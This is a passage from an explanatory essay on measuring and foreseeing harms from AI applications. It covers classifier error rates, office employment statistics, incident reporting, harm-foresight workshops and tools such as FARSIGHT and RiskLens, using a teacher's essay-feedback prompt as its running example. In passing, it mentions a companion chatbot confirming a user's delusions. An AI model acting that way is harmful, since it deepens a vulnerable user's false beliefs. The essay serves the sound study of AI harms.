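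Making the classifier more cautious also helps. Dobi and colleagues write their instructions to keep false alarms low, because with a true rate of 0.1 per cent, flagging even 0.1 per cent of harmless items would make about half of all detections false. If 0.07 per cent is the share of users OpenAI's classifier flagged, it can't have wrongly flagged more than that, so it must be more cautious than the one in the example. But if it wrongly flagged just 0.035 per cent of users, half of the 560,000 people were false alarms. Missed cases would push the true number back up. OpenAI published no error rates with its estimates, so readers can't tell which effect is larger.

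### The missing office jobs

Some harms cannot be found by sampling conversations. If AI reduces hiring, the evidence has to come from employment statistics, which also reflect everything else that affects the economy. In the United States, employment in finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services peaked in November 2022. By early 2026 it had fallen by 1.9 per cent, while private employment elsewhere had risen by 4.1 per cent, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, chief economist at the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research organisation, estimates that these sectors have roughly 3 million fewer jobs than if their pre-pandemic trend had continued. He writes that the gap does not come mainly from mass layoffs. AI is only one possible cause.

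These 3 million jobs are the difference between counted and projected employment, and the projection is open to dispute. Employment in the four sectors grew by 1.9 per cent a year from 2015 to 2019, and Levanon extended that growth rate to 2026. Actual employment was about 8 per cent below his projection. If he had assumed growth of 1.5 per cent a year, the shortfall would have been roughly a million jobs smaller.

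The timing also suggests that AI is not the only cause. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the month employment in these sectors peaked. Hardly any company could have replaced staff with it by then, so something else must have started the decline, though AI may have prolonged it. Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026) lists automation as a cause, along with companies correcting their pandemic overhiring and streamlining their operations. In slides from March, Levanon (2026) adds immigration policy and a working-age population that has stopped growing. These last two should slow hiring in general, so they don't easily explain why office jobs fell while other jobs increased. AI could explain why the sectors' output kept growing as their employment shrank, but so could companies letting go of staff they had never needed.

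Better data could separate these causes, because each should leave a different pattern:

| Possible cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| AI | Hiring falls most for tasks that models do well, in companies that adopted AI, and only after they did |
| Correction of overhiring | Hiring falls most in companies that grew fastest during the pandemic, whatever the task, and recovers once they are back to their earlier size |
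| Streamlining | Companies remove layers of management or merge departments, including companies that make little use of AI |
| Fewer available workers | Vacancies stay open for longer and pay rises |

To check these patterns, researchers would need to know when each company started using AI and for which tasks, and to link this to its payroll, vacancies and size before the pandemic. National employment totals don't include this information. Even with it, comparisons between companies could mislead, because a company that wants to cut staff may adopt AI for that reason. Interference is also a problem, as in trials, because a company that uses AI well may take customers from a rival, which then stops hiring.

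Even if AI caused the entire gap, the gap alone would not measure harm. Some of the people who would have held those office jobs presumably found work in other sectors, and how much they lost depends on what that work pays and whether they like it. The 3 million figure is therefore a poor estimate of the harm, though it is a good reason to collect company data.

### Should companies have to report harm?

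Much of the missing information already exists inside companies, which choose what to publish. OpenAI released its rates of distress in October 2025 and left them out of its update four months later. Pinterest measures harmful content every day, but keeps the absolute rates for sensitive topics confidential. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report some incidents, but TIME notes that only the most serious qualify. *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement* (Esmer and Ozel, 2026) argues for a standardised, independently verified system to track AI's harms. Incident reporting has contributed to major safety improvements in aviation, healthcare and nuclear power.

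Standardised reporting matters because of differences like the factor of 23 that McBain and colleagues describe. They recommend that companies report crises, requests for clinical help and general emotional conversations separately. A useful report would also state the amount of use and the classifier's error rates, so that readers could correct the figures themselves.

A dispute from October 2026 shows why verification matters. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent's account. The parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that linking can take several hours to work and that most of the tests had probably ended before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters.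 Common Sense Media, the non-profit that published the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. The public can't check either claim, though an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could do so quickly.

The usual objections are cost, privacy and gaming. Cost is the weakest of them for a large company. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it is supposed to read. But estimating a rate takes only a sample, and Dobi and colleagues found that labelling with a language model cost less than a tenth as much as human review. People still have to check some of the labels, which could be too much for a small developer, so it would make sense to exempt products with few users, such as a prompt a teacher shares with her colleagues, from having to file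 anything.

Privacy is a more serious problem. One person who worked on OpenAI's chats felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Sharma and colleagues reduced the intrusion by having models read the conversations and summarise them without identifying details, but privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations, so they couldn't see whether a user got better or worse over several months. An outside auditor can sometimes work with limited access. For a study published in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce, an independent evaluator, anonymised information about how people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude. Transluce published a privacy-preserving dataset and a template of its legal agreements, which others could reuse. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the main purpose was to make simulated users more realistic rather than to audit rates.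 To check a rate, somebody has to read at least some real conversations, perhaps from users who have agreed to it, even if those users are not typical.

The hardest objection to answer is that companies can game their reported rates. A company can lower its rate by narrowing the definition of harm or by using a classifier that misses more cases, and neither helps users. Worse, a company that looks harder for harm will find more of it and appear more dangerous than a careless competitor. An auditor could reduce both problems by applying the same definition and classifier to random samples from every company, and by requiring any company that changes its method to publish results under both the old and new methods for a while. At least at first, regulators should also punish false or missing reports rather than high rates, because a company that expects a fine for every case it finds has good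 reason to stop looking.

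## Judgement in advance: workshops, scenarios and harm checklists

A teacher who is still writing her prompt has no incident reports, usage logs or exam results to consult, so she has to work out what might go wrong, alone or with others. Because people tend to do this poorly without help, designers and researchers have developed several methods for it.

### Why developers miss harms

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought that forecasts fail either through lack of nerve, when the forecaster can't accept that something entirely new is possible, or through lack of imagination, when the forecaster's picture of the future is too simple. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020) apply this distinction to AI in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*. Their main concern is that developers imagine too few of the people a system will affect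 and too few of the situations in which it will affect them. They worry less about nerve, since developers already treat nearly every problem as one that AI might solve.

For example, developers built general sentiment classifiers, which judge the emotional tone of a text, to assess product reviews. Other people later used such classifiers to predict suicidal intent. An error that would barely matter to a shop could then lead to a death, even if nobody has changed the software. Developers can also overlook indirect stakeholders, such as an academic whom students rate on a website.

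Harms also go unforeseen for reasons other than lack of imagination. The Computing Community Consortium's *Addressing Harms* (2024) argues that many are "willfully unforeseen". Companies reward employees for writing code and universities reward academics for publications and grants, so neither group has much reason to look for problems. Developers also tend to work far from the communities that would easily spot a harm. But some effects are hard to predict. Self-driving cars, for example, may use less energy per mile and still raise total emissions if people travel more. Dorton, Ministero and colleagues (2023), in *Foresight for ethical AI*, call foresight exceptionally difficult because new behaviour emerges when AI becomes part of a complex organisation.

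These explanations call for different remedies. A workshop can help a team that has never thought about the pupils' parents, but it will probably do much less for a team that has thought about them but has a launch date to meet.

### What researchers wrote when a conference asked

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement about its broader impact on society, both good and bad. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected all 1,898 statements. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. About 10 per cent of papers effectively opted out, for instance by stating "Not applicable", including 25 per cent of theory papers and 2 per cent of papers on applications. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times, though Ashurst and colleagues acknowledge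 that such counts are a crude measure.

Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read 300 of the statements closely. Efficiency was the most common impact they counted, appearing in 30 per cent of statements, usually as a technical merit. Bias or fairness appeared in 24 per cent, privacy in 19.3 per cent, the environment in 10 per cent and labour in 6.3 per cent. These figures overstate how many authors foresaw a harm, because they include people who expected their method to reduce bias or protect privacy. Some authors denied that their work could have any negative effect.

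Boyarskaya's team noticed similar habits in 35 papers that were available before the conference. Some authors equated harm with war or mass disaster, or with anything that might delay a technology's deployment. Others blamed any future damage on malicious users or careless engineers. A few did better, for example by considering the online workers who would have to review and label data.

The researchers who wrote these statements had little guidance and little reason to try. The conference told authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and in a small survey that Ashurst and colleagues cite, just under half of the authors had spent less than an hour on theirs. The statements therefore don't show how well researchers could foresee harm if they made a serious effort. Researchers who publish a general method also know less about how it will be used than a teacher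 knows about her own classroom.

In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist, on which authors report whether they discussed potential negative impacts. Boyarskaya and colleagues had already warned that checklists tend to ignore differences between applications and may narrow people's idea of what counts as harm. Still, many harms are familiar enough to find without much imagination. A checklist question about where pupils' essays are stored will prompt the teacher to find out, which she might otherwise forget to do.

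### Cards, a game and a worksheet

Several methods that go beyond a checklist come from value-sensitive design, an approach that Batya Friedman and colleagues began developing in the 1990s. Designers who follow it identify who has a stake in a technology and which values it affects, study those people through interviews or observation, and examine how particular features support or undermine those values. The distinction between direct and indirect stakeholders also comes from this approach.

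Friedman and Hendry's Envisioning Cards (2012) turn it into short exercises. The original set has 32 cards on four themes: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness, meaning what happens when a technology becomes widespread. Each card has a title and a picture on one side, and a topic with a small design task on the other. A team draws a card, spends a few minutes on the task, and returns to its design with what it has learned. If they drew a card about time, the teacher and her colleagues might describe an English lesson five years after the school adopted the essay tool.

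In Judgment Call, a game that Ballard, Chappell and Kennedy presented in 2019, players write fictional product reviews. The group chooses a product and lists its stakeholders. Each player then receives a stakeholder, an ethical principle such as fairness or privacy, and a rating from one to five stars, and writes the review that this stakeholder might leave. A player who receives a parent, fairness and two stars might complain that her son gets corrections to his commas while his friend gets questions about his ideas. The players read their reviews aloud and discuss how the product would have to change. The game may make criticism easier, because players who receive a low rating have to criticize the product. But if no player knows what it is like to learn English at thirteen, a review written from the view of a pupil who is doing so will be guesswork.

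Microsoft's harm modelling is closer to a worksheet. A team works through four steps:

1. State the purpose of the technology.
2. List its use cases, including misuse and uses that nobody intended.
3. List the direct and indirect stakeholders.
4. Consider which harms each group might suffer, and rate them by severity, scale, probability and frequency.

For the fourth step, Microsoft provides categories of harm: injury, denial of important services, infringement of human rights, and erosion of social and democratic structures. Wang and colleagues' FARSIGHT, which builds on harm modelling, suggests use cases, stakeholders and harms automatically.

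### Harm modelling for the essay tool

The teacher might define the tool's purpose as helping pupils revise a first draft when she has no time to write full comments. That already excludes some uses, such as marking. With five use cases, six groups of stakeholders and Microsoft's four categories of harm, she would have 120 combinations to consider, so she needs to pick the ones that seem most serious or most likely. An hour's work might produce something like this:

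| Use case | Who could be harmed | Possible harm | Rough rating | Change to the prototype |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher sends pupils comments on their drafts | A pupil still learning English | She gets corrections and little practice in argument | Moderate, fairly likely, with every essay | Leave out descriptions of pupils, and ask for a question about the argument first |
| The teacher stops reading the drafts herself | A pupil who writes about being hurt at home | No adult notices | Very severe, rare | The teacher reads every essay before she sends comments |
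| A colleague asks the tool for marks | Pupils close to a grade boundary | A pupil misses a place in a higher set because of a mark nobody can explain | Severe, plausible, once a term | Tell the tool not to give marks, and tell colleagues why |
| Pupils get hold of the prompt and use it at home | Pupils who ask it to rewrite their work | They never learn to revise | Moderate, likely, weekly | Set some revision in class without the tool |
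| The whole school adopts the tool | Future pupils | The writing course drifts towards what the model comments on | Slight for each pupil, but affects everyone, likelihood unknown | Keep one assignment a term unchanged and compare the essays over the years |

Someone thinking only about writing lessons would probably miss the harm in the second row. Past cases can suggest such harms. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) sorts 1,331 reported AI incidents involving people under 18 into categories that include self-harm, manipulation and dependency, leaks of private data, and violations of rights or fair procedure. A teacher who goes through these categories may well ask what happens when an essay contains a cry for help. In *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (2023), students in one university class said that reading incident reports introduced them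 to cases they had never seen, though this doesn't show that they became better at foreseeing new ones.

The ratings are the weakest part of the table. The teacher has no data on how often pupils disclose abuse in essays, and a colleague might rate every row differently. She should not turn the ratings into numbers and multiply them, because a rare catastrophe and a constant nuisance could then get the same score even though they need different responses. The last column is more useful. Most of the changes in it require only a sentence in the prompt or a rule she sets for herself.

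The procedure also works less well towards the bottom of the table. The first two rows concern a pupil the teacher can easily picture. The last row describes a slow change in an institution, and the worksheet gives her no way to work out how it would happen or how likely it is.

### When the model isn't good enough for the job

In *AI Mismatches*, Saxena, Jung and colleagues (2025) instead start by comparing the performance a system would need for its use to be safe and worthwhile with the performance it can realistically achieve. If the achievable performance falls well short, the team should change the idea or drop it before building anything.

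The same model can be good enough for one use of the essay tool and dangerous for another. If the teacher reads every draft and deletes bad comments, each one takes her a few seconds, so moderate performance is enough. But if the school relies on the tool to flag essays that suggest a child is in danger, the same performance could be dangerous. Out of 5,000 essays a year, perhaps ten contain such a sign. A tool that catches 90 per cent of them would still miss about one child a year, and with only ten cases the school could hardly tell whether the true figure was 90 per cent or 99. A better model would miss fewer, but the school would still have trouble showing that it was good enough. It is safer for a teacher to keep reading every essay and use the tool's flags only as a second check.

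Saxena and colleagues developed the method by analysing 774 AI cases and extracting factors that affect whether performance is adequate. They arranged these factors in seven matrices, which show how the factors relate and where the risk is high. They applied the method themselves to six existing systems. These case studies show that the matrices can organise an analysis, but they do not show that another team would reach the same conclusions, or would have reached them before anyone knew how the systems performed.

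The method also seems less suited to harms from systems that perform well, because it looks for systems that perform worse than their use requires. Those harms include much of the societal harm that people fear from AI. If the essay tool's comments were excellent, there would be no mismatch, but pupils might depend on the tool even more. A team could use AI Mismatches to reject ideas that won't work and harm modelling to consider what could happen if the remaining ideas succeed.

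### Asking the people who would be affected

All the methods so far let a team imagine other people's lives without speaking to them. For *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) instead collected judgements from 251 students at two European universities, most of them studying computer science or another technical subject. After a one-hour lecture on bias and harm, each student read two short scenarios about a flawed AI system for diagnosing disease or hiring staff. One system, for example, had been trained on data that left out part of the population. The scenarios cast the reader as a patient, a job applicant, a developer, or the hospital or company. The students then chose up to two harms from a list. ChatGPT answered the same questions, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

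For students in the patient's role, damage to health and well-being came first or joint first for all five types of flaw. Students in the applicant's role mostly chose lost opportunities. Neither result is surprising, but students in the developer's role often chose damage to the developer's own well-being, which a team that thinks only about users could easily overlook.

ECHO's finer distinctions are less reliable. Each scenario received only about 16 responses, and the researchers looked for harms that people chose unusually often for a particular flaw. They examined 205 combinations of flaw and harm and reported 23 as statistically notable. At their lenient threshold, roughly ten would pass by chance. One of the 23 links unrepresentative hiring data to "technology-facilitated violence" against the developer. That result rests on 12 per cent of responses, or about two people. Tantalaki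 and colleagues acknowledge that students sometimes chose this harm when the scenario contained no violence. The researchers present the statistics as exploratory and recommend larger samples.

ECHO also can't show whether ordinary people notice harms that experts miss. The students chose from a list based on Shelby and colleagues' five types, so they couldn't name a harm that wasn't on it. The researchers left out social system harms because these are too diffuse to attribute to particular development decisions. That made the task manageable but removed the harms for which foresight is most needed. As Tantalaki and colleagues point out, students are also not a substitute for people who hold the roles in the scenarios.

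Open-ended methods avoid the problem of a fixed list. In PARTICIP-AI (2024), Mun and colleagues asked 295 people from varied backgrounds to propose uses for AI and describe what could go wrong. Participants also considered what harm might result from not developing each use, then decided whether somebody should develop it. One harm they described, a loss of trust in AI and in institutions, complemented those that experts had defined. For the essay tool, this suggests asking what parents would think of the school if they discovered that a model had written the comments their children took seriously.

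In one study by Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 119 news consumers, technology developers and content creators wrote scenarios about how generative AI might affect the news. In another of their studies, 106 Americans wrote short stories about the future effects of personal chatbots and explained why those effects mattered to them. A story needs a character and a sequence of events, which makes it harder to offer only a vague warning that somebody might misuse the technology. But a vivid story can also make an unlikely event seem probable. These studies are good evidence of what people consider plausible and important, which may differ from what will happen.

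It probably helps to give people something to react to. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) watched 11 people search an image generator for harmful biases. Participants often found problems when they thought about places they had lived or jobs they knew, but most did not draw on their own lives until the researchers told them to. Deng and colleagues also describe earlier work in which people with disabilities reviewed AI-generated images and saw that the images mostly showed disabled people as lonely wheelchair users.

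Both groups were examining the outputs of a finished system, so neither was judging in advance. But someone who builds with prompts has real outputs to show on the first afternoon. The teacher could show a few pupils and parents real comments and ask each how they would feel about getting comments like these every week. She would learn more from that than from asking whether they have concerns about AI.

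### Do the predictions come true?

No study appears to have recorded the harms a team predicted for an AI application and later checked which of them occurred. Without one, nobody knows how accurate any of these methods is, or whether harm modelling predicts better than an hour's unstructured thought. Researchers who evaluate such methods usually measure something else, such as whether participants found the exercise helpful or whether their answers form a sensible pattern.

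*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) comes closest. Its researchers extracted about 3,000 distinct risks from nearly 460,000 model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. They compared these risks with 967 risks from 43 frameworks, mostly written by researchers, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Developers focused on technical issues such as bias and safety, while researchers focused on broader social effects. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which are common among the incidents.

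This is a useful warning to anyone listing harms, since deliberate deception is easy to overlook when you mean well by your own product. But the comparison is between two large collections of risks, and the incidents mostly involve different systems from the ones on the model cards, so it does not test anyone's predictions. Fraud is also more likely to make the news than a slow loss of skill, so it may be overrepresented among the incidents. And a developer may foresee a harm but decide not to publish it.

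A single case can make foresight look good or bad, depending on which part one reads. The longest NeurIPS statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, an ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use, and listed fraudulent academic essays as an example of misuse more than two years before many teachers began to worry about them. It did not discuss people becoming emotionally attached to chatbots.

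A proper test would measure both the share of actual harms that a team predicted and the share of its predictions that came true. Suppose a team lists 40 possible harms, and three years later researchers establish that ten harms have occurred, eight of which were on the list. The team predicted 80 per cent of the actual harms, but only 20 per cent of its predictions came true. It could have raised the first figure by listing many more harms or by writing vague entries. The test would therefore have to limit the length of the list, require specific entries, and compare the result with a list from people who had not used the method. The NeurIPS statements would be a good place to start, because they are public, dated and collected in one dataset.

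Even then, a correct prediction can look wrong if people act on it and prevent the harm. For example, the teacher might predict that a child's disclosure will go unread, and so read every essay herself. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* observes that discriminatory algorithms have so far done less damage than the literature on them suggested. The researchers may have exaggerated, or their warnings may have made companies more careful. Finding out would require comparing companies that acted on the warnings with similar ones that did not.

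### Is it only speculation?

Critics can reasonably object that lists of harms are speculation. A team can always imagine another disaster, and imagined disasters may frighten people away from useful products. *Anticipatory AI Ethics* concedes that people are not very good at predicting complex social phenomena. It argues that designers must still anticipate harm, and should try to get better at it, because some technologies may do serious damage before anyone can devise a remedy.

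CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm*, from an AI safety centre at Northwestern University, is aimed at companies that don't try to anticipate harm because they can't anticipate all of it. It recommends looking at what happened with similar products, asking practitioners to write scenarios, and considering what would happen if an assumption behind the business changed. For example, a social network funded by subscriptions would have less reason to keep people on the site all day. A school could ask how the essay tool would differ if its vendor were paid for each comment instead of an annual fee.

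Defenders of these methods also reply that the lists are meant to direct attention, not to forecast. Tantalaki and colleagues place ECHO in a tradition called anticipatory governance, in which people explore plausible effects early without claiming to know what will happen. On this view, the teacher uses the list to decide which comments to check and which pupils to talk to, and she loses a little time if an entry proves wrong.

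This reply is convincing when a team uses its list to decide what to test, but less so when the team uses it to decide what to build. When Wang and colleagues' fictional teacher Rosa abandons her essay tool, she relies on a forecast, and if it is wrong, her pupils lose feedback they could have had. The more people stand to lose from a decision, the more evidence it needs beyond the fact that someone can imagine a harm.

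For each harm on her list, then, the teacher could write down what she would expect to see if it were real. If pupils are becoming dependent on the tool, their revisions in class without it should get worse over the term. If the comments favour correct form for some pupils, they should differ when she runs the same essays with and without a description. Some harms are too rare or too slow to check this way, but if the precaution is as easy as reading each essay before she sends the comments, she can take it without knowing whether the harm would occur.

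## Software that suggests harms while a prompt is being written

Most people who write prompts never fill in a harm worksheet. Wang and colleagues interviewed ten prototypers at Google and found that none of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually thought about harms while prompting. Several research teams have therefore built software that suggests possible harms, so that prototypers don't have to start with a blank worksheet.

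This software can use a language model to suggest possible harms of the application, or it can search published reports for harms involving earlier technology. The reported harms have usually happened, but they involved somebody else's product. A language model's suggestions can fit the application closely, though the harms they describe may never happen.

### Harms generated by a language model

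*AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) mainly uses the first source. A user of the system, also called AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), briefly describes an application and chooses which kinds of faulty behaviour to consider. GPT-3 proposes stakeholders, and the user corrects the list. AHA! then makes a table with a row for each stakeholder and a column for each behaviour, and writes an unfinished scenario for every cell. For a hiring system, one scenario describes the reader as an applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified, and ends with "you may be harmed because". Online workers and GPT-3 each complete the scenario three times.

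In a scenario for the essay tool, the reader might imagine being a pupil who is still learning English and whose weak arguments the tool keeps overlooking. The scenario could plausibly end with the pupil reaching her exams believing that her arguments are fine.

The researchers tried AHA! on five applications and collected 4,113 completions, of which only 7 per cent made no sense or described no harm. The kind of harm often changed with the direction of the error. For example, the completions more often described groups being demeaned when a content moderation system missed toxic posts, and people losing opportunities or resources when it flagged harmless ones. Whether an error happened once or repeatedly made no significant difference in any of the five applications. That is discouraging for anyone interested in societal harm, which usually comes from repetition. The wording may explain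 this result, since in one case the two versions differed only in using "a post" or "posts".

Online workers and GPT-3 listed about the same number of kinds of harm, but not all the same ones. For a system that monitors employees' messages, the workers listed an average of 13.7 kinds per stakeholder, GPT-3 listed 14.1, and the two together listed 19.2. Buçinca and colleagues take this as a reason to use both. However, the combined list drew on six completions per scenario, while each separate list drew on three, so six completions from either source alone would probably have closed some of the gap.

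AHA! covers only harm from faulty behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out harm from malicious use and from systems that work as intended. It would therefore miss the harm to pupils who come to depend on excellent comments on their essays. The five test applications also all made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, whereas comments on an essay can go wrong in many more ways.

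Generated harms can also be too vague to act on. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) describes a tool that tries to prevent this by instructing GPT-4.1 to name one risk in under ten words and include how it arises. "Misclassifies resumes from non-English names as lower quality" is acceptable, but "Creates bias in the system" is not. The tool also uses a second model to search the web for related incidents.

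### Harms found in published reports

*BLIP* (Pang, Santy and colleagues, 2024) starts from journalism, partly because earlier attempts to generate consequences with language models had given rather generic results. The system collects articles from MIT Technology Review, TechCrunch, The Verge and WIRED. A keyword search for social media, voice assistants and virtual reality returned 42,405 articles. A classifier discarded those with unpromising titles, such as product announcements, which left 26,628. GPT-3.5 then classified 2,616 of these as discussing undesirable consequences for society.

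For each of these, GPT-3.5 writes a short summary of the consequence and assigns it to one of ten areas of life, such as health, politics or the economy. Users see the summaries as cards in random order, can filter them by technology or area, and can open the original article.

That last option is important because 8 of the 50 summaries the researchers checked were inaccurate. According to one, people would talk to their devices more than to each other, but the only problem mentioned in the article, which was about a translation feature, was possible mistranslation for people with thick accents. The sorting into ten areas is even less reliable, with 38 per cent of 150 test articles placed in the right one. Many consequences could reasonably belong to more than one area, but a user who filters for "politics" will still miss some relevant results.

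BLIP's users, mainly computer science researchers, choose a subject and browse, and the tool isn't connected to a prompt. Schools are not among the three original subjects, so the teacher would have to import articles herself. Editors at four technology magazines also chose which consequences to cover, and they are unlikely to have chosen a gradual change in how one school teaches writing.

A single model can also combine the two sources. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* explores this by further training language models on harms reported in the news so that they can propose similar harms for other technologies.

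### How FARSIGHT works

FARSIGHT, by Wang and colleagues, works inside the program where people write prompts, either as a browser extension for Google AI Studio or as an add-on for programming notebooks. Every time the user runs a prompt, FARSIGHT compares it with more than 3,000 news reports from the AI Incident Database.

The comparison uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how alike two lists are is their cosine similarity:

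similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position, and |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), it is 0 because the products cancel out. The calculation is the same for FARSIGHT's lists of 768 numbers.

FARSIGHT treats a report as irrelevant if its similarity to the prompt is below 0.69, as remotely relevant between 0.69 and 0.75, and as moderately relevant above that. (Wang and colleagues sometimes call these numbers distances, but the method makes sense only if a higher number means a closer match.)

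An alert symbol above the prompt shows the number of remotely relevant reports in an orange circle and the number of moderately relevant ones in a red circle. Its three styles (neutral, caution and warning) are progressively harder to overlook. It never blocks the user's work, because people soon learn to ignore warnings that interrupt them too often.

Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with two panels. One lists the headlines of up to 30 relevant reports, with links. The other shows ways people might use the application, each with a possible harm. A language model writes both the uses and the harms, and sorts the uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses (in medicine, finance or law, for example) and misuse.

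Another button opens an editable tree. FARSIGHT first summarises the prompt for the user to correct, and the corrected summary becomes the root. Clicking the root produces use cases, clicking a use case produces stakeholders, and clicking a stakeholder produces harms. By default there are six use cases, two of each kind. Each use case has three direct and two indirect stakeholders, with one harm each, which makes 30 harms. The user can change, add or delete any entry, have the model redo everything below it, rate the severity of each harm, and export the result. The model also labels each harm with one of Shelby and colleagues' five types.

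### The essay prompt in FARSIGHT

Wang and colleagues' fictional teacher, Rosa, runs her essay-feedback prompt and sees a warning. The sidebar's reports on AI in education are mostly about pupils who cheat, but Rosa wants to know what happens when a teacher uses AI to comment on essays. The generated use cases are closer to her situation. In one, teachers use the tool to give feedback on student writing, and the harm is that students may feel the feedback isn't personal.

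Rosa opens the tree and finds the same harm there. She had never considered it, but it makes sense to her because the model knows nothing about her pupils. She therefore rates it very severe. She deletes a suggestion that teachers will lose their jobs. She isn't sure about another suggestion that the school might be legally liable, so she keeps it to discuss with colleagues.

Next to "teacher" she notices an empty box with the question "increased labor?". FARSIGHT labels such boxes with random categories of harm to encourage users to add their own harms. In response, she writes the most practical objection in the story, which is that checking the comments takes time. The story illustrates how the designers hoped people would use FARSIGHT, but it is not evidence that people use it this way.

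The generated harms vary in quality. Wang and colleagues print a long list for a prompt that labels posts as toxic or not. One perceptive item is that customer service agents may lose the skill of recognising abusive customers themselves. Another is that victims of terrorism may be re-traumatised by "AI-generated content", although this application only generates labels. The list also repeats, in almost identical words, that various stakeholders "may feel frustrated or anxious" about the tool's accuracy. Google's PaLM 2 generated the list, and current models would very likely make fewer such mistakes.

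### Why similarity is only a proxy for risk

FARSIGHT's alert is based on the assumption that a prompt is riskier if it resembles many reports of past incidents. Wang and colleagues present this as a proxy because nobody can reliably calculate an application's societal risk from its prompt.

The thresholds show how loose the proxy is. To set them, the researchers took 1,000 prompts written at Google and found each prompt's highest similarity to any report. They chose 0.69 and 0.75 because 20 per cent scored below the first and 70 per cent below the second. Because the alert ranks a prompt against other people's prompts, about 80 per cent of similar prompts will have at least one relevant report and 30 per cent will have a red circle, however safe or dangerous the applications are. The number of alerts will also gradually rise as the database grows, unless somebody resets the thresholds, because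 a new report can raise a prompt's highest similarity but never lower it.

Similarity mostly reflects subject matter. When Wang and colleagues plotted the reports' embeddings, self-driving cars formed one cluster and machine translation another. Rosa's prompt is about essays and students, so it lands near articles on the same subjects, most of which were about cheating. The number of matches also depends on press coverage. FARSIGHT compares prompts with news reports rather than incidents, so a scandal covered by 20 newspapers can count 20 times.

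Much of what determines the risk isn't in the prompt. One teacher might try the essay prompt on five drafts while an education ministry uses the same prompt for every school in the country, and both would see the same symbol. A precaution could even make the alert worse, because adding "do not write the essay for the pupil" may move the teacher's prompt closer to the reports about cheating.

The most serious problem is that a new kind of harm would score low. A prompt for a companion chatbot could have looked harmless if it was written before any newspaper had reported that such a chatbot confirmed a user's delusions. The same applies to harms that never become news. Incident databases leave out diffuse harm, such as a writing course gradually drifting towards what a model comments on, so there is no report for a prompt to resemble. A neutral symbol may therefore mean that the application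 is safe, that its dangers are new, or that they are too diffuse for anyone to report. The label "no similar reports found" would be more accurate.

The alert is still useful. A false alarm takes the user only a glance to check, and a real report is a good way to convince someone that harm is possible. FARSIGHT also generates its use cases and harms regardless of the alert level, so a user who opens the sidebar despite a neutral symbol can still find a harm that has no precedent. But a user reassured by the neutral symbol will probably not open the sidebar.

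### RiskLens: matching features as well as text

Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026), in *RiskLens*, try to find more useful incidents by comparing how systems work and whom they serve. Their user describes a product, not a prompt. GPT-4o then assigns the product one value for each of eight features, such as "healthcare" for its application domain. It has already done the same for the incidents, which come from AIAAIC and numbered 2,034 by June 2026. RiskLens gives each incident a score:

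score = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜ × similarity + b)

Each m is 1 if the product and the incident have the same value for a given feature and 0 if they don't. Each β is the weight of a feature, and βₜ is the weight of the similarity between the two descriptions' embeddings. The constant b shifts all scores equally, and σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1 without changing the order. An incident scores higher the more features it shares with the product and the more similar the wording of their descriptions. RiskLens shows the top five incidents, along with generated scenarios of how something similar could happen to the product, ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, and suggested precautions.

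RiskLens learned the weights from 40,000 pairs of products and incidents. GPT-4o rated each pair from 1 to 5 on logical coherence, factual accuracy, contextual relevance, match of application domain, practical implementability and exploitability. The average of the six ratings, rescaled from 0 to 1, became the pair's relevance label. For example, ratings of 4, 5, 4, 3, 3 and 2 average 3.5, which gives a label of (3.5 − 1) / 4 = 0.625. Training found the weights that best reproduced these labels. The application domain feature received a large weight, which is unsurprising because one of the six ratings was for matching domains.

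The table shows how RiskLens might rank two incidents for the essay tool. One is a report of pupils who cheated with a chatbot. The other is the British government's 2020 grading algorithm, which, as Buçinca and colleagues recount, predicted students' scores in cancelled A-level exams and gave about 40 per cent of students lower grades than they expected. The weights come from RiskLens, but the matches are only a plausible guess at what GPT-4o would assign.

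| Feature | Weight | Pupils cheat with a chatbot | Algorithm predicts exam grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology type | 1.178 | Match | |
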